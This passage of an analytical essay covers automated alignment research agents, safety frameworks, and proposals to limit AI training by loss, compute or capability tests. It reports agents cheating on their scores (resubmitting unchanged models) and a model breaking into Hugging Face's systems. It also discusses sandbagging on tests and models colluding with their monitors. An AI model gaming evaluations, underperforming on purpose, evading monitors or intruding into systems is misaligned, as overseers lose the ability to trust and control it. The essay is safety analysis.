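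The group also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. Each researcher had written a paper on at least one of the failures and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Model use costs about $4 an hour per agent, so five agents working for 6.4 hours cost about $130, while a researcher paid for the full eight hours cost $1,200. Neither figure includes the cost of processors.

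Anthropic does not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could learn from about 150 attempts. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check for side effects and scored above zero. A person who had seen those results might have fixed the problem on a second try.

Choosing the best of many noisy scores also overstates the agents' performance. If 150 equally good methods each had a random error of about 3 points, the top score would be about 8 points too high. Anthropic's most striking figures are for deception, where the agents closed 85% of the gap and people closed 20%. But the human figure is an average over six researchers' methods, and Anthropic puts the agents' lead over the best human method at only 20%.

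Chen and colleagues instead suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine the best ones. In 30 further runs, they gave the agents a human idea to start from, and these did no better than 30 runs without one. This suggests that agents need little further direction once people have agreed on a score. It doesn't show that human ideas are useless, because both kinds of run began with the same survey of human research.

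The group also had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat stronger model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found roughly 2,400 training examples that closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. But the Petri audit both guided the search and produced the final score, and the comparison covers only these ten failures.

### Goals with no score

The study provides much less evidence about goals with no score, because Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly for having public benchmarks. They left out harder problems such as scalable oversight, which means supervising an AI whose work people can't reliably judge. They cite a 2026 paper in which Bowkis and others argue that automated researchers can be dangerous on such problems because people may not notice their mistakes. The study first appeared as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate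 Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures.

Some failures have no benchmark because they are new, or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one. Others are too rare to measure easily. If a model does something dangerous in one conversation in 100,000, a test would need about a million conversations to find ten cases, and an agent comparing 150 methods would need 150 million. A service with 10 million conversations a day would still produce about 100 cases daily.

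The time needed for testing is another obstacle. The agents could try hundreds of methods because each took half an hour to train, but some failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. Their concern applies the third position's argument about slow checks to safety.

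A monitor also found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. None of the methods the group reported came from an attempt in which the agent cheated. The monitor read the agents' reasoning, which usually revealed what they were doing, but Anthropic warns that future models' reasoning may not.

### What a safety framework can track

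AI companies publish safety frameworks that set out which dangerous skills will trigger which precautions. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a risk has to meet five conditions before the company tracks it closely. There must be a plausible route to a harm that is severe (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage), new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The risk must also be measurable, meaning OpenAI can find or build tests that closely track the potential for harm.

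Three areas met the conditions: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. At the High threshold in each area, OpenAI requires safeguards before release. At the Critical threshold, it also requires them during development. Under the framework, the company must halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards.

OpenAI put five other risks into "research categories", some because it can't yet measure them rigorously and some because they cause harm only indirectly. One is sandbagging, in which a model does worse on a test than it would in real use. Another is undermining safeguards, for example by colluding with the AI systems that monitor it. These also affect the risks OpenAI tracks, since a model that sandbags on a hacking test will seem to be below the threshold. OpenAI proposes to find ways around the sandbagging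 or to assume a cautious upper limit on the model's ability.

Persuasion is in neither group. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company handles it through other policies, such as restrictions on political campaigning. Christiano's example of an easily measured goal, winning Bob's vote, therefore falls outside the framework. It would also be hard for the slow decline he describes to meet the measurability condition, because the usual measures would keep improving.

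Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that the framework covers only specific, named and measurable dangers. There is a good reason to require that dangers be measurable, because if nobody can test whether a model has crossed a threshold, a company can always say that it hasn't. Where no benchmark exists, it is better to use a looser measure than to drop the requirement. OpenAI sets its High threshold for self-improvement at the point where a model helps as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with what they had in 2024. Its staff poll, in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest model, asked almost exactly this question and, though crude, is better than no measure.

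By August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework as its models approached or crossed the framework's thresholds, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The company had found that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Another unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold.

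### A limit based on the loss

In the essay that gave OpenAI's loss figures, Pachocki proposed a different kind of limit, in which companies would agree not to train models below a certain loss, or past a threshold on some related measure, until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific milestone. They would then agree on the next limit. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. He doubts that research on alignment and monitoring will keep pace with the rush of pretraining discoveries he thinks possible from 2027.

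Sam Altman backed Pachocki's proposal and connected it to the voluntary White House accord that six technology companies had signed in September, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. But Pachocki did not name a first limit or a date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports that Reuters also pointed out that the proposal doesn't define the milestone or a way to measure or verify it.

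The most common objection is that different tokenizers and training data make companies' losses hard to compare. Microsoft's test on OpenAI's files and the bits-per-byte measure partly address this. Mowshowitz argues that companies can start without a common scale, because the most useful information at first is how the loss changes within one company's series of models. But a limit would give companies a reason to choose their training data strategically. If the shared test contained only code, a company could train on less code and stay within the limit while its model improved at biology. A test with many kinds of text would make this strategy harder.

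Gains after pretraining are a more serious problem. An agreement not to go below a loss of 0.90 would have allowed both GPT-4o and o3, although o3 scored 22 points higher on Anthropic's capability index. It would have ruled out GPT-4.5, which scored 12 points lower than o3. Pachocki's proposal does allow for "other measurements". And if pretraining creates the abilities that later training brings out, a limit on the loss would still restrict what later training can achieve, though nobody knows by how much.

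Companies may also be unable to publish the figures. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had recently sold shares to the public and was in a quiet period until 14 December, during which releasing its losses might have exposed it to lawsuits. He also complains that Anthropic preferred capability tests but did not name one. Kaplan's December reply gave a partial answer by naming the capability index.

### Compute, loss or capability tests

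Governments and companies could instead limit the compute used in training or set limits according to what a model can do in tests. Each kind of limit gives a different amount of warning:

| Limit on | When a company knows it will cross the limit | What the limit can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | While it plans the run | Better methods that get more ability from the same compute |
| Loss | Approximately before the run, from small experiments, and exactly during it | Gains from reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better tools |
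| Capability tests | Once it has a model to test | Skills that nobody tests for, and skills the model hides |

A limit on compute is the easiest to plan for and probably the easiest for outsiders to check, since they can count processors and hours. But efficiency keeps improving, so the same amount of compute can train more capable models over time. According to Mowshowitz, a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, prefers a limit based on the loss for this reason.

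Suppose a company's best model has a loss of 0.76 and the agreed limit is 0.70. Suppose also that the loss has a floor that more compute can't lower, and that the part above the floor shrinks in proportion to compute to the power −0.15. If the floor is 0.5, the company would reach the limit with about six times as much compute. If it is 0.6, the company would need about 23 times as much. A regulator who wanted a compute limit equivalent to a loss of 0.70 would therefore have to guess the floor. If better methods then made training four times as efficient, the company could reach 0.70 with a quarter of the compute, but a limit on the loss would still take effect at 0.70.

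Capability tests come closest to measuring the harms people want to prevent, and they can detect gains that don't show up in the loss. But they can't be done before a training run starts, and one round of testing isn't enough. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it could sometimes improve models "without major new training runs", so a model that passed a test in March might fail it in June with better tools. A limit could combine all three measures. Regulators could use compute to decide which runs need oversight, and companies could use the forecast loss to decide when to prepare and test results to decide what they may release.

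### Planning for an advance of known size

Suppose a company expects its next model's loss to fall from 0.76 to 0.70. At the rate METR measured after February 2026, that would take a little under five months. The company doesn't know which skills will appear, but it can book outside testers and reserve compute for them. It can also pause the run at 0.74 and 0.72, give each checkpoint enough post-training to reveal its abilities, and have people look for new skills without a fixed list.

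Some precautions work even if developers don't know which dangerous skills a model will have. A company can isolate the model from the internet, restrict who uses it and record what it does. These measures are expensive. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its compute costs. Training a model to refuse particular requests adds less to running costs, but it only works once someone knows which requests are dangerous.

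Planners should also leave a margin below any limit to allow for gains from later training. The 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 is a reasonable starting point, though larger gains may be possible. If a company thinks a model would need extra safeguards at 165 on the index, it should have them ready by the time a model with only light post-training scores about 143.

Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to forecast new alignment failures. It would learn from past generations of models to use what developers knew about one generation to predict the failures of the next. This could help a company decide which benchmarks to build first. But a company with ten generations of models has only nine examples to learn from, and the most important failures may have no precedent. Chen and colleagues also propose a tool that turns a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a full test.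 That seems more dependable because it only requires someone to notice the failure once.

These proposals change which people a safety team needs. If agents can easily search for fixes once a benchmark exists, people's time is better spent finding failures nobody has measured, building tests for them, and working on problems such as scalable oversight that may never have a good metric. A company that gave most of its safety compute to agents improving benchmark scores would report rapid progress but could still neglect those problems.

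Pachocki's milestone needs the same care because the condition for going past the proposed limit is hard to measure, although the limit itself is easy to measure. Under commercial pressure, companies might accept an easily measured substitute for that condition, such as the share of known kinds of misconduct that a monitor catches. A stricter test would have one team secretly train models to misbehave in ways the monitor's builders have never seen, and another team try to find out what is wrong with each model. Companies would have to agree on the pass mark before any of them was close to the limit.
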